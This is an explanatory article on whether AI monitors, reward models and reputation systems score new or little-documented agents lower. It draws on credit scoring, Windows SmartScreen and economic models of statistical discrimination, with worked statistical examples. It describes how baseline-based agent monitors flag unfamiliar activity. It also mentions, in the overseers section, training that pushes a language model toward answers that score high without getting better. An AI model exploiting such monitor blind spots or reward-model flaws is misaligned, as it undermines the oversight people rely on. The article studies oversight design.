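# Data-richness bias: do AI monitors and reward models distrust what has little history?

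## What does it mean for an overseer to be biased against the unknown?

Companies use software to monitor their AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks on their own) because no human can read everything the agents do. The monitoring software relies on past data, and has far more of it for some agents than for others. Lenders, app stores and online marketplaces faced the same problem earlier with people and programs.

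Suppose two agents work in a company's finance department. One has a year of logged work, and the other started this morning. They are equally good, in that a careful reviewer would refuse two of every hundred requests from either one. Both now ask to open the payroll database for the same legitimate reason, and the same monitor checks both requests. The monitor approves the older agent's request, which looks ordinary because that agent has opened the database every month, but holds the new agent's request because there is no earlier activity to compare it with.

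The agents are invented, but companies already sell monitors that work from baselines. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it. Its "unfamiliar resource access" alert fires when an agent tries to access resources it does not usually use, and administrators can set a policy that blocks risky agents. The alert is sensible, since an agent that suddenly tries to open unfamiliar files may be under an attacker's control. But every file is unfamiliar for a new agent, so the designers of any such monitor have to decide how to treat agents that don't have a baseline yet.

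Data-richness bias is a tendency to trust something more, or score it higher, because more data exists on it, when its true quality is no higher. Trust here refers to how the system treats something, including what it lets through, what it scores highly, and what it sends to a human for a second look. Researchers can test for the bias by holding true quality fixed, varying the amount of data, and seeing whether the treatment changes. If a new agent makes worse requests, or if the monitor held its request because it came at three in the morning, the treatment has a different cause. Calling the tendency a bias doesn't settle whether the treatment is justified. There can be good reasons to be wary of newcomers, chiefly that a bad actor can abandon an identity with a bad reputation and return under a new one.

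A long record tends to raise a good agent's score and lower a bad one's. A monitor that gave every newcomer the average score would therefore underrate the good newcomers and overrate the bad ones, and the two errors might cancel out. Comparing two good agents shows how the bias works, but judging a whole system requires testing agents across the full range of quality.

### The overseers

An overseer is any system that judges an AI's inputs, outputs or actions. A monitor is an overseer that watches an agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them. OpenAI uses one on its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it covered tens of millions of the agents' sessions in five months, and about 1,000 conversations, many of them staged by OpenAI's own testers, set off moderate-severity alerts.

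A reward model learns to score an AI's answers from pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score high, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes how this training can push the language model toward answers unlike those in the reward model's own training data, where scores rise but the answers get no better. An AI judge is a language model that developers ask to grade an output or to choose between two. It often needs no special training, so what it treats as normal depends largely on the text it learned from.

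Anomaly detectors learn what ordinary activity looks like and flag whatever departs from it. They can work without examples of harm, which makes them useful against new attacks. An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input is unlike the data a model was trained on. Its alarm means that the model's answer may be unreliable, not that the input is dangerous.

A reputation score summarizes the past behavior of an agent, a seller or a piece of software, usually from ratings or observed outcomes. A newcomer has no past behavior to summarize, which engineers call a cold start.

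### Known good, known bad and unknown

An overseer may have evidence that an agent is good, evidence that it is bad, or hardly any evidence. Windows SmartScreen, which checks the reputation of downloaded programs, treats these three cases differently. text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024), a post by a Microsoft Defender employee writing for himself, describes the responses. A "Known Good" program runs without a prompt, a "Known Bad" one is blocked with a red dialog, and an "Unknown" one gets a blue dialog that asks the user to confirm. The post advises developers who see the red dialog to look for malware in their product, and those who see the blue one to check that they have signed the file and then wait.

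Smart App Control, a related Windows feature, treats unknown programs differently from SmartScreen. If Microsoft's service cannot make a prediction about a program, Smart App Control lets it run only if it has a signature from a recognised authority. Otherwise it blocks the program by default, as it does malware. SmartScreen's own treatment of files with no history has also changed. According to text/plain, files signed with an expensive "extended validation" certificate started with a positive reputation from about 2013 to 2019, but now every certificate has to build its own.

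Overseers that store one number per agent have trouble distinguishing a mixed record from no record. Subjective logic, described in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026), avoids this by splitting an opinion into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to one, plus a base rate *a*, the probability to assume without evidence. *PaTAS* (2025) applies this scheme to neural networks and derives the quantities from counts of positive and negative evidence. Written as (*b*, *d*, *u*), the opinion of an agent with a long record, half of it bad, is near (0.5, 0.5, 0), while that of a new agent is (0, 0, 1). The usual way to reduce an opinion to one number is *b* + *a*·*u*, which gives both agents 0.5 if the base rate is 0.5. With a base rate of 0.1, the new agent scores only 0.1, while the agent that fails half the time still scores about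 0.5.

The overseer is uncertain about the two agents for different reasons. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, use the standard terms for this distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty is real randomness, as in a coin toss, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrives. More observation will settle what the new agent is like, but it will not make the erratic one steadier.

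Sometimes an overseer returns no score. Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, calls failure or harm caused by insufficient input data "algorithmic exclusion", and compares it to a satnav that has a good map but cannot locate the car in a tunnel. A loan applicant without a score has not been scored wrongly, so whether data-richness bias follows depends on how the lender treats the missing score.

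### Five routes from little data to low trust

1. A pessimistic default: the overseer starts every newcomer at a low score and raises it only as good evidence comes in.
2. An explicit penalty for uncertainty: the overseer marks an estimate down for being unsure, as in the selection rule of *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), which picks the answer with the best lower confidence bound on its reward.
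3. Rarity used as a sign of harm: the overseer flags what is unusual because it is unusual.
4. A less accurate model for rare cases: the overseer learned from few examples of some kind of input and makes more mistakes on it, though no rule in it mentions novelty.
5. A required minimum record: the overseer withholds full approval until enough history exists, which for a new program under SmartScreen can take, by Microsoft's estimate, "several weeks and hundreds of clean installs".

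Designers choose a default, a penalty or a minimum record, and can look up what they chose. Inaccuracy on rare cases tends to come from the training data without the designers knowing. Suspicion of rarity falls between the two, because designers know the system looks for unusual cases but may not know how many of them are harmless. For example, Microsoft warns that one of its detectors, which looks for unusual sign-in tokens, has a higher than normal chance of false positives.

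Low trust is not inevitable, and some overseers trust the unknown too much. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models a decision maker who sees each candidate's true quality plus random noise, with more noise for one group and no real difference in quality between the groups. If the decision maker takes the top scorers and has places for fewer than half the candidates, the noisier group gets more than its share, because noise spreads out scores and puts more of that group at the very top. With places for more than half, the noisier group gets less than its share, because more of its members also land at the very bottom. Reward models can also favour or penalise uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues derive a cautious rule, in which uncertainty lowers an answer's score, and, from a different starting point, an optimistic counterpart,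 in which uncertainty raises it.

People can also be too trusting of what they don't know. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that software developers tended to trust coding agents when working in unfamiliar areas. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, because the lines "looked legit". These are people's accounts of their own habits, so they apply only loosely to automated overseers, but they are evidence against the assumption that unfamiliarity always leads to distrust.

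### Two tests of fairness

The first test is calibration. If an overseer is calibrated, then, for example, 2% of the requests it scores at 2% risk turn out to be harmful, for newcomers and incumbents alike. The second test is equal false-positive rates, which means the overseer flags the same share of harmless requests in each group. A calibrated overseer can still fail the second test.

Suppose incumbents and newcomers each make 10,000 requests, and 200 in each group are harmful. The monitor can use incumbents' records to sort their requests into ordinary and odd. It has no such records for newcomers, so it assigns each of their requests the average risk of harm, 2%.

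| Requests | Stated risk | Number | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents, ordinary | 0.5% | 9,000 | 45 |
| Incumbents, odd | 15.5% | 1,000 | 155 |
| Newcomers, all | 2% | 10,000 | 200 |

Every stated risk is correct, so the monitor is calibrated. If it holds every request with a stated risk above 1%, it holds 845 of the incumbents' 9,800 harmless requests (8.6%) and all 9,800 of the newcomers'. If the limit is 5%, it holds none of the newcomers' harmless requests but lets through all 200 of their harmful ones. With the same lack of information about the newcomers, the monitor holds either all of their requests or none, depending on the limit.

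The groups in this example are equally risky on average. When groups differ in average risk, the tests are harder to reconcile. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that calibration is compatible with balanced errors only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Balanced errors mean that average scores are the same across groups among harmless members, and also among harmful members. Equal base rates don't guarantee this balance. In the example, the monitor could achieve it by giving everybody 2%, but it would have to ignore the incumbents' records.

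An identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, and that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, gives the size of the effect for yes-or-no decisions:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, PPV the share of flagged requests that are harmful, FPR the share of harmless requests that are flagged, and FNR the share of harmful requests that are not flagged. If 4% of newcomers' requests and 2% of incumbents' requests are harmful, and PPV and FNR are both 20% in each group, the monitor flags 13.3% of newcomers' harmless requests and 6.5% of incumbents'. Harmless requests from newcomers are flagged more often because a larger share of newcomers' requests are harmful.

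Whether that is unfair is disputed. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against treating equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object that such rates mostly reflect how risk is spread within each group. Using Florida data on defendants, they showed that a score could reach equal rates by discarding information about black defendants until its predictions for them were barely better than chance. They also criticize calibration as a measure of fairness. A bank that scored people by postcode alone could be calibrated and still turn away creditworthy applicants in poor districts, much as the monitor above turns away good newcomers. The false-positive rate is still useful for studying data-richness bias, because it measures the share of harmless cases that an overseer stops.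 It needs to be reported with the stated risks and the threshold, because a drop in the rate could otherwise simply mean that the overseer has got worse at its job.

### The earlier idea of uncertainty bias

"Data-richness bias" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Lee and colleagues use "representation bias" for a related problem, where sparse data on marginalised groups can inflate their apparent risk. Goodman and Flaxman's *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) describes the nearest earlier concept, "uncertainty bias". It arises when two conditions both hold: one group is underrepresented in the sample, so predictions about it are less certain, and the algorithm is risk averse, so it favours predictions with narrower confidence intervals, other things equal.

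They illustrated it with a simulated lender. Each synthetic dataset held 500 people, white and non-white, who all had the same 95% chance of repaying. The lender approved an applicant only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for repayment was above 90%. It always approved white applicants but rejected all non-white applicants whenever they made up less than 30% of the population, because fewer than 150 people were too few to keep the lower end of the interval above 90%.

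The simulation shows that the effect is possible, but it doesn't measure how many real lenders use such a rule. It also covers only one of the five routes, the penalty for uncertainty, and it concerns groups in a dataset, whereas an AI agent may lack data simply because it is new. Both conditions matter. A lender who used only the estimate, around 95% for everyone, with no penalty for uncertainty, would have approved nearly all applicants in both groups, except where a very small sample happened to contain a run of defaults.

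## How does a short record lower a score?

Suppose a company lets an AI agent work unsupervised only if the agent succeeds in at least 90% of its tasks. Agent A has succeeded in 190 of 200 tasks and agent B in 19 of 20, so both have an observed success rate of 95%. Agent C arrived today and has no record. If the company compared only observed rates, A and B would tie and C would have no score. Most scoring rules break the tie, and which agent scores higher depends on the rule.

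### Averages that lean on a default

A common approach is to treat an agent's true success rate as unknown and assign a probability to each possible value. The simplest starting assumption is a uniform prior, which makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely before the agent does any work. After *s* successes in *n* tasks, Bayes' rule turns the uniform prior into a Beta distribution, a curve that narrows as results accumulate. Its mean is

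(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

This is the observed rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives 191/202 (0.946) for A, 20/22 (0.909) for B, and 1/2 for C.

Two imaginary tasks hardly matter next to A's 200 real ones, but they make up a noticeable part of B's total. Statisticians call this shrinkage: the rule pulls an estimate toward a default value, and pulls harder when there is less data. In the general version the designer picks a default *d* and a weight *m*, and an agent with observed rate *r* over *n* tasks scores

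(*nr* + *md*)/(*n* + *m*)

The uniform prior corresponds to a default of 0.5 and a weight of 2. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports a default of 0.5 and a weight of 10 for agents' votes in a deployed system. With those values, A would score 0.929 and B 0.800.

Shrinkage lowers B's score only because the default is below 0.95. With a default of 0.95, all three agents would score 0.95. With a default of 0.99 and a weight of 10, the order would reverse: C would score 0.99, B 0.963 and A 0.952. A default of 0.5 raises the scores of bad agents, and raises them more when the record is short. Under the uniform prior, an agent that failed 19 of 20 tasks scores 0.091, while one that failed 190 of 200 scores 0.054.

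Under the uniform prior, A and B both clear a gate (a minimum score for admission) of 0.9. Some designers set the gate much higher. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a proposed protocol for controlling what agents may see and influence, raises an agent's trust level only if the posterior mean (the average of the updated distribution) exceeds a threshold such as 0.98. An agent starting from a uniform prior would need 49 operations in a row without a violation to exceed 0.98.

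### Scoring by the worst plausible rate

An overseer can also score each agent by the lowest success rate that its record makes plausible. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommended this to web programmers who had to rank items with very different numbers of ratings, and he reports that the method caught on at Reddit, Yelp and Digg. It uses an interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. With *p* for the observed rate and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

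[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Wilson's interval contains every true rate that would make the observed record unsurprising, meaning that the observed rate *p* lies within 1.96 standard errors of that true rate. It computes the standard error from each candidate true rate. The more familiar textbook interval computes it from *p*, which goes wrong for short, flawless records. An agent with 10 successes in 10 tasks would get a textbook interval of zero width at 100% and could pass any gate, whereas Wilson's lower bound for that agent is 0.722. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that Wilson's interval avoids collapsing to zero width because it is not centred on the observed rate.

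Wilson's interval works well on small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared ways of computing intervals for AI evaluations. On yes-or-no data with 15 observations, Wilson's interval contained the true value 95.6% of the time, while the ordinary bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data, did so 69.4% of the time.

The lower bound is 0.910 for A and 0.764 for B, so only A passes a gate at 0.9. For C the formula would divide by zero, so programmers have to decide how to handle unrated items. One version of Miller's code gives them a score of 0, the same as an item with a thousand ratings, all negative. Another version leaves them off the list.

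An agent with an observed success rate of 95% needs about 140 tasks before its lower bound reaches 0.9, and one that never fails needs 35. Among agents whose true success rate is exactly 95%, about 70% would pass the gate after 200 tasks. None would pass after 20 tasks, because even 20 successes out of 20 give a lower bound of only 0.839. This difference in pass rates is data-richness bias, since only the amount of data differs.

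The company still has a reason to refuse B. Under the uniform prior, the probability that an agent's true rate is below 90% is 0.8% for A and 36% for B. If the company gated on the posterior mean, about 18% of agents with a true rate of 85% would get through after 20 tasks, and fewer than 2% after 200. The lower bound keeps those agents out, but it also refuses every good agent with the same amount of history.

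### Scoring by the best plausible rate

The upper end of Wilson's interval is 0.973 for A and 0.991 for B. An overseer that ranked agents by this number would put B first, since B's record is consistent with a higher true rate. Some systems rank by upper bounds to give newcomers a trial.

Arena, a leaderboard for language models, reports each model's best and worst possible ranks. It calculates the best by assuming that the model's true score is at the top of its interval and every rival's is at the bottom, and the worst by assuming the opposite. It sorts the list by the plain score, so a model with few votes gets a wide range of possible ranks but isn't placed lower because of it.

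A designer can also choose a score between the average and the extremes. Miller (2012), in *Bayesian Average Ratings*, starts from the Beta distribution and asks how much worse it is to rank an item too high than too low. If overrating is five times as bad, the best score is the value that the true rate has a one-in-six chance of falling below. Miller writes, "We did not stuff the prior belief with down-votes," so the penalty for a short record comes entirely from treating overrating as worse than underrating.

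| Scoring rule | A (190 of 200) | B (19 of 20) | C (no record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.950 | 0.950 | none |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 0.946 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| Miller's rule, overrating five times as bad | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.167 |
| Wilson lower bound | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0 by convention |
| Wilson upper bound | 0.973 | 0.991 | 1 by convention |

The records are the same in every row. Only the rule's treatment of uncertainty changes, and this determines whether B scores below or above A.

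### Noisy signals and strict gates

Economists met the same problem in hiring, where an employer may find it harder to judge candidates from one group than from another. Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, proposed a model of it, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, worked out when it produces unequal treatment. The employer cannot see a worker's true quality *q* and sees only a signal such as a test score, *y* = *q* + *u*, where *u* is random noise. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the best estimate of quality is

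(1 − *γ*)·*α* + *γ*·*y*, where *γ* = Var(*q*)/(Var(*q*) + Var(*u*))

Here *α* is the group's average quality. The estimate is another case of shrinkage, because a noisier signal gets less weight and the group average gets more.

An AI overseer has precise signals about incumbents and noisy ones about newcomers. Suppose true quality in both groups has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for incumbents and 1.1 for newcomers. The weight on the signal is then 0.80 for incumbents and 0.45 for newcomers.

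| | Incumbents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Signal needed for an estimate above +1 | 1.25 | 2.21 |
| Share of the group that passes a cut-off at +1 | 13.2% | 6.9% |
| Share that passes a cut-off at −1 | 86.8% | 93.1% |
| Share with true quality +1.5 that passes at +1 | 69% | 26% |
| Share with true quality −1.5 that passes at −1 | 31% | 74% |

At the strict gate, incumbents are about twice as likely to pass as newcomers, although the groups are equally good. The overseer's initial estimate is that a newcomer is average, and a noisy signal seldom raises that estimate enough to pass. At the lenient gate, newcomers benefit because an average estimate is enough to pass and a poor signal lowers it only slightly. Nearly all above-average candidates in both groups pass the lenient gate, so the newcomers' advantage there goes mostly to weak candidates whom the overseer would have caught with better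 data.

Aigner and Cain stress that in Phelps's version, where each worker's pay equals their estimated productivity and there is no cut-off, the two groups earn the same on average. High scorers from the group with the noisier test earn less than high scorers from the other group, but its low scorers earn more. Because average pay is equal, Aigner and Cain denied that the model described economic discrimination at all. They reserved that term for cases in which equally able groups receive different average pay, which *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) calls "group-level" statistical discrimination. A cut-off is enough to produce this difference. In their most extreme illustration, one group's test is perfect, the other's is worthless, and a legal minimum wage equals average productivity. If hiring has any cost, employers take the better half of the first group and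 nobody from the second.

Morgan and Várdy (2006), in *Diversity in the Workplace*, built a fuller model of a hiring threshold. An employer interviews candidates one at a time and hires the first whose probability of being able to do the job passes the threshold. Minority candidates are as able as the majority, but their interviews are noisier because they and the employer communicate differently. Suppose half of all candidates can do the job and the employer requires 95% certainty. A noisy interview will rarely provide enough evidence to reach that threshold. If the employer requires only 5%, a noisy interview will rarely lower the probability enough to rule a candidate out, so minority candidates are overrepresented among those hired.

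The gap widens quickly as the threshold rises. Morgan and Várdy consider a case where 30% of candidates are competent and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for the majority and √2 for the minority. Their formula implies that, at a threshold of 0.7, a competent majority candidate is about six times as likely to be hired as a competent minority one. (They put the ratio at almost 140, which matches a standard deviation of 2 for the minority.) The employer also fires a larger share of its minority hires at every threshold. When firing becomes more expensive, a selective employer raises the threshold, which puts minority candidates at a greater disadvantage. By the same logic, designers who become more afraid of admitting a harmful agent will set a stricter threshold, which will hurt good newcomers more than good incumbents.

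A gate is strict or lenient relative to the overseer's estimate of an average newcomer's risk. A monitor that requires 99% confidence that a request is harmless is strict if 98% of requests are harmless and lenient if 99.9% are. The monitor in the earlier table stopped all of the newcomers' requests at one risk limit and none at the other because their average risk lay between the two limits.

All of this assumes that the overseer accounts for how noisy each signal is. The selector that Emelianov and colleagues modelled does not, so it favours the noisier group when places are scarce. In the same two groups, 18.6% of incumbents and 25.1% of newcomers pass a cut-off of +1 on the raw signal. Such a selector may be unaware of the difference in noise, or may choose not to use group information. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) reports the opposite result for a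 selector that applies Bayes' rule: it underrepresents the noisier group when it picks fewer than half the candidates. Which group loses at a strict cut-off therefore depends on whether the overseer shrinks its estimates.

Candidates may also try to influence their signals. In the model of *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), groups with noisier signals still have lower approval rates. But a decision maker who had to invite only one group before screening anyone would prefer the noisier group, because its members behave less strategically.

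### Risk aversion

So far the overseer has used only its best estimate. Aigner and Cain also consider an employer who dislikes uncertainty itself and values a worker at the estimate minus *k* times the variance that remains after the employer sees the signal. They derive this rule from a utility function in which a shortfall lowers utility more than an equal surplus raises it, and *k* grows with that asymmetry.

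In the example above, the remaining variance is 0.20 for incumbents and 0.55 for newcomers. If *k* is 1, the share passing the strict gate falls to 9.0% for incumbents and 1.1% for newcomers, while 81.4% of incumbents and 74.9% of newcomers pass the lenient gate. Newcomers lose their advantage at the lenient gate, so a sufficiently cautious overseer disfavours them at both gates.

Designers of reward models have arrived at the same formula. Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can replace the model's beliefs about an answer's reward with more pessimistic ones, but who faces a larger penalty the further they depart from the original. If the reward is normally distributed with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the cautious score is *μ* − *σ*²/(2*β*), where *β* sets the strength of the adversary's penalty. This is Aigner and Cain's discount with *k* = 1/(2*β*). As *β* grows, the score approaches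 the mean. As *β* approaches zero, the exact version of the rule, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, scores an answer by the worst reward considered possible.

Such caution can improve results. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write 512 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems and used a reward model to pick one. The reward model alone picked a correct answer 71.5% of the time. Subtracting a penalty for answers unlike the language model's typical ones raised accuracy to 81.1%. The reward model was reliable mainly on typical answers, and a pool of 512 is likely to contain some odd ones that it overrates. These figures are averages, however, and a correct but unusual answer could still have lost to a more conventional one.

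Aigner and Cain doubted that risk aversion could explain much of the pay gap between black and white workers. They argued that a large firm can spread its risks over many workers, less cautious employers can bid up the pay of undervalued ones, and a large pay discount would give someone a reason to develop a better test. These forces may be weaker for AI agents. A company that runs thousands of agents can spread the risk of ordinary errors, but not the risk of a single disastrous one. If the company's monitor distrusts an agent, the agent usually has no other monitor to turn to.

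### A mistaken default

Shrinkage is most harmful when the default is wrong. The default's error enters the estimate with weight 1 − *γ*, which is 0.20 for incumbents and 0.55 for newcomers in the example. If the overseer believed that both groups averaged −0.5 when they averaged 0, incumbents' scores would fall by 0.10 and newcomers' by 0.27.

*Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) analyses how such errors interact with the amount of information. In a version of its simplest case, 95% of new agents are sound, but the overseer believes that only 80% are. With no records, every newcomer scores 0.80. With complete records, sound agents score 1 and unsound ones 0, so the average rises to 0.95. If the overseer had believed that 99% were sound, complete records would have lowered the average from 0.99 to 0.95. Through this effect,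 more data raises the average score of a group that the overseer underrates and lowers that of a group it overrates. Escudé and colleagues separate this from a second effect, in which better information lets firms match workers to suitable tasks, which never lowers the average. A group can therefore be better documented and better regarded than another but still receive less on average, provided the overseer overrates the less documented group.

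Aigner and Cain assumed that competition would drive out employers with mistaken beliefs, and for a long time most researchers left such beliefs out of their work. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) reviewed empirical economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% considered inaccurate beliefs. They warn that researchers can mistake discrimination based on false beliefs for prejudice, or for discrimination based on accurate beliefs.

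The same confusion can arise with an AI overseer. The risk-averse overseer with *k* = 1 subtracts 1 − *γ* from every estimate. An overseer that is indifferent to risk but wrongly believes that average quality is −1 instead of 0 subtracts the same amount, so nobody could tell the two apart from their scores alone. But proof that newcomers average 0 would raise only the second overseer's scores, by correcting its mistaken belief. The risk-averse overseer already uses the correct average and would keep subtracting the penalty until each newcomer had a longer record.

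## What happens to borrowers with thin credit files?

Economists have measured the effects of a short record most thoroughly in consumer lending, because American lenders have used automated scores for decades and eventually learn who repaid. Tens of millions of Americans have a thin file, a credit record whose entries are too few or too old to score reliably.

### How a score is built

Three nationwide credit bureaus collect reports from lenders on people's loans, balances and payments. A scoring company uses past borrowers' files to estimate the probability *p* that someone will default, which usually means falling at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. It then converts the estimate into points with a formula of the form

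score = *a* + *b* × log((1 − *p*)/*p*)

where *a* and *b* are constants that set the scale. The estimate draws on five kinds of information: the number of accounts, the length of the history, past defaults, how much credit the person is using, and the mix of loan types. Income is not among them.

Someone who has had one credit card for a year has made about twelve payments. Some people with that record are careful and others have been lucky so far, and a credit model has almost no data to tell them apart. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the loss of accuracy among mortgage applicants. Their main measure is the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85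 for those with 10 to 14.

Borrowers with even less data have no score at all. A record is "insufficient" if it has too few accounts with enough payment history, and "stale" if it shows no recent activity. In 2015, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, published a widely cited but incorrect count of people without scores. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) revised the count and added figures for 2020.

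| Share of US adults | 2010, as first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Unscored, stale record | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Unscored, insufficient record | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| No record ("credit invisible") | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The original data left out records that held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the Bureau counted those people as having no record. It also made a smaller error in the other direction by counting people as having a record when a lender had only made an inquiry about them. The correction cut the number of credit-invisible adults in 2010 from 25.9 million to 13.5 million. The share of adults without a score fell only from 19.3% to 18.4%, because most of the newly found records were too thin or too old to score. By 2020 that share had fallen to 12.5%, or about 32 million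 adults. More records are unscorable because they are out of date than because they contain too little history, and people can lose a score just by not borrowing for a while.

Many others have a score based on very little history. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study for the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, cites an estimate by the credit bureau Equifax that 62 million consumers had two or fewer accounts in 2022, whether or not they had a score. Lenders may set extra requirements for these people or use different pricing models. Lenders also tend to distrust people who have no score. According to Zhao and Cochran, lenders who use traditional models often reject people with little or no history, or treat them as extremely high risk.

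### What would refused applicants have done?

Whether that distrust is deserved depends on whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Lenders see defaults only among the people they approved, who are not a random sample. Computer scientists call this problem "selective labels", and credit analysts call attempts to estimate the missing outcomes "reject inference". In a revised draft from June 2021, Blattner and Nelson note that differences in accuracy between groups tend to be smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants, so ignoring refused applicants would hide part of the problem.

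The researchers had credit records for 50 million anonymized consumers from TransUnion, one of the three major credit bureaus. They linked these to property deeds, data on mortgage lenders, and a marketing dataset with names and addresses, which they used to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. They classed applicants as "low-income" if their estimated income was in the bottom quarter.

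Blattner and Nelson first tried to fill the gap by looking at applicants' other loans. Most people who fail to get a mortgage still have a credit card or a car loan, so they checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on one of those within two years of applying. About 36% of refused applicants fell that far behind, compared with 9.5% of approved ones, so on average lenders were refusing riskier people.

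Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit*, a summary for general readers, describes defaults on car loans and mortgages as correlating very closely. Blattner and Nelson found a weaker link in the study itself when they checked approved applicants, whose mortgages they could also follow. Of those who defaulted on another loan, 42% also defaulted on the mortgage, compared with 4% of those who did not. But only 35% of mortgage defaulters had defaulted on another loan, so using defaults on other loans as a substitute measure misses most mortgage defaults.

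The second way used bank examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which directs regulators to encourage banks to lend in poorer areas. Examiners check each bank every two or five years, depending on its size, and banks lend more in those areas shortly before an examination. The date is fixed in advance, regardless of local conditions, so the extra loans should go to people whom the same bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. If a bank makes ten extra loans and gets three extra defaults, borrowers at the margin default 30% of the time.

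If lenders' information were worthless, marginal borrowers, who barely got a loan, would default no more often than average borrowers, so the gap between the two shows how much lenders know. Among non-minority borrowers, 6.3% of marginal and 4.2% of average borrowers defaulted. Among minority borrowers the rates were 6.9% and 5.5%, a smaller gap. The two marginal rates are close. If lenders had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, the marginal rate would have been lower for minority borrowers than for non-minority borrowers. These estimates are imprecise, and the one for low-income borrowers (13.8%, with a standard error of 7.9 points) is especially so because examinations had only a weak effect on lending to them.

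### How much of the approval gap is noise?

The score's AUC, measured by defaults on other loans, was 0.805 for minority applicants, 7% lower than the 0.863 for everyone else. For low-income applicants it was 0.787, 9% lower than the 0.868 for those with higher incomes.

To measure the effect of this, Blattner and Nelson fitted a version of the noisy-signal hiring model to the mortgage market. In their model, a lender sees two signals, the credit score and everything else it knows about an applicant. They estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, but only about 1.2 times as large for low-income applicants as for higher-income ones. They then simulated a market in which both disadvantaged groups had scores as precise as everyone else's, with their true risk unchanged.

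| | Approval rate, estimated | With equally precise scores | Gap to the other group, estimated | Gap with equally precise scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 37.4% | 45.4% | 17.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Low-income applicants | 35.7% | 36.5% | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |

Blattner and Nelson say this reduces disparities by up to 50%, which holds for minority applicants but not for low-income ones. The 8 points that minority applicants gain are data-richness bias in the strict sense, because the simulation changes only the quality of the data. The remaining 9.1 points come from other differences, including a higher average risk of default.

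Noise in credit scores also causes mistakes in borrowers' favour. Blattner and Nelson count an approval or refusal as mistaken if a lender who knew the applicant's true probability of default would have decided otherwise. If scores were equally precise for all groups, the rate of mistaken refusals for minority applicants would fall from 9.7% to 6.0%, and the rate of mistaken approvals from 14.1% to 5.1%. For low-income applicants, mistaken approvals would fall from 9.9% to 5.5%, but mistaken refusals would rise from 6.2% to 8.6%, leaving some creditworthy applicants worse off.

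They also simulated a lender that had only the credit score. Mistaken refusals rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and doubled to 12.6% for low-income applicants, but rose by less than a percentage point for the better-documented groups. The other information lenders have about an applicant therefore matters most where the score is unreliable.

These results all come from a model that assumes normally distributed risk and perfect competition, and does not let interest rates vary with risk. They also describe mortgage applicants, who probably include few of the 7 million people with no credit record.

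### A better model or better data?

There are two explanations for the noise, and they call for different remedies. The first, which Blattner and Nelson call modelling bias, is that the files contain enough information but the algorithm uses it badly. One model may serve two groups for whom the same entry means different things, and US law prevents scoring companies from using race to correct for this. Or the model may fit the majority best because most of its training examples come from that group. The second, data bias, is that the files themselves contain less information, which no algorithm can make up for.

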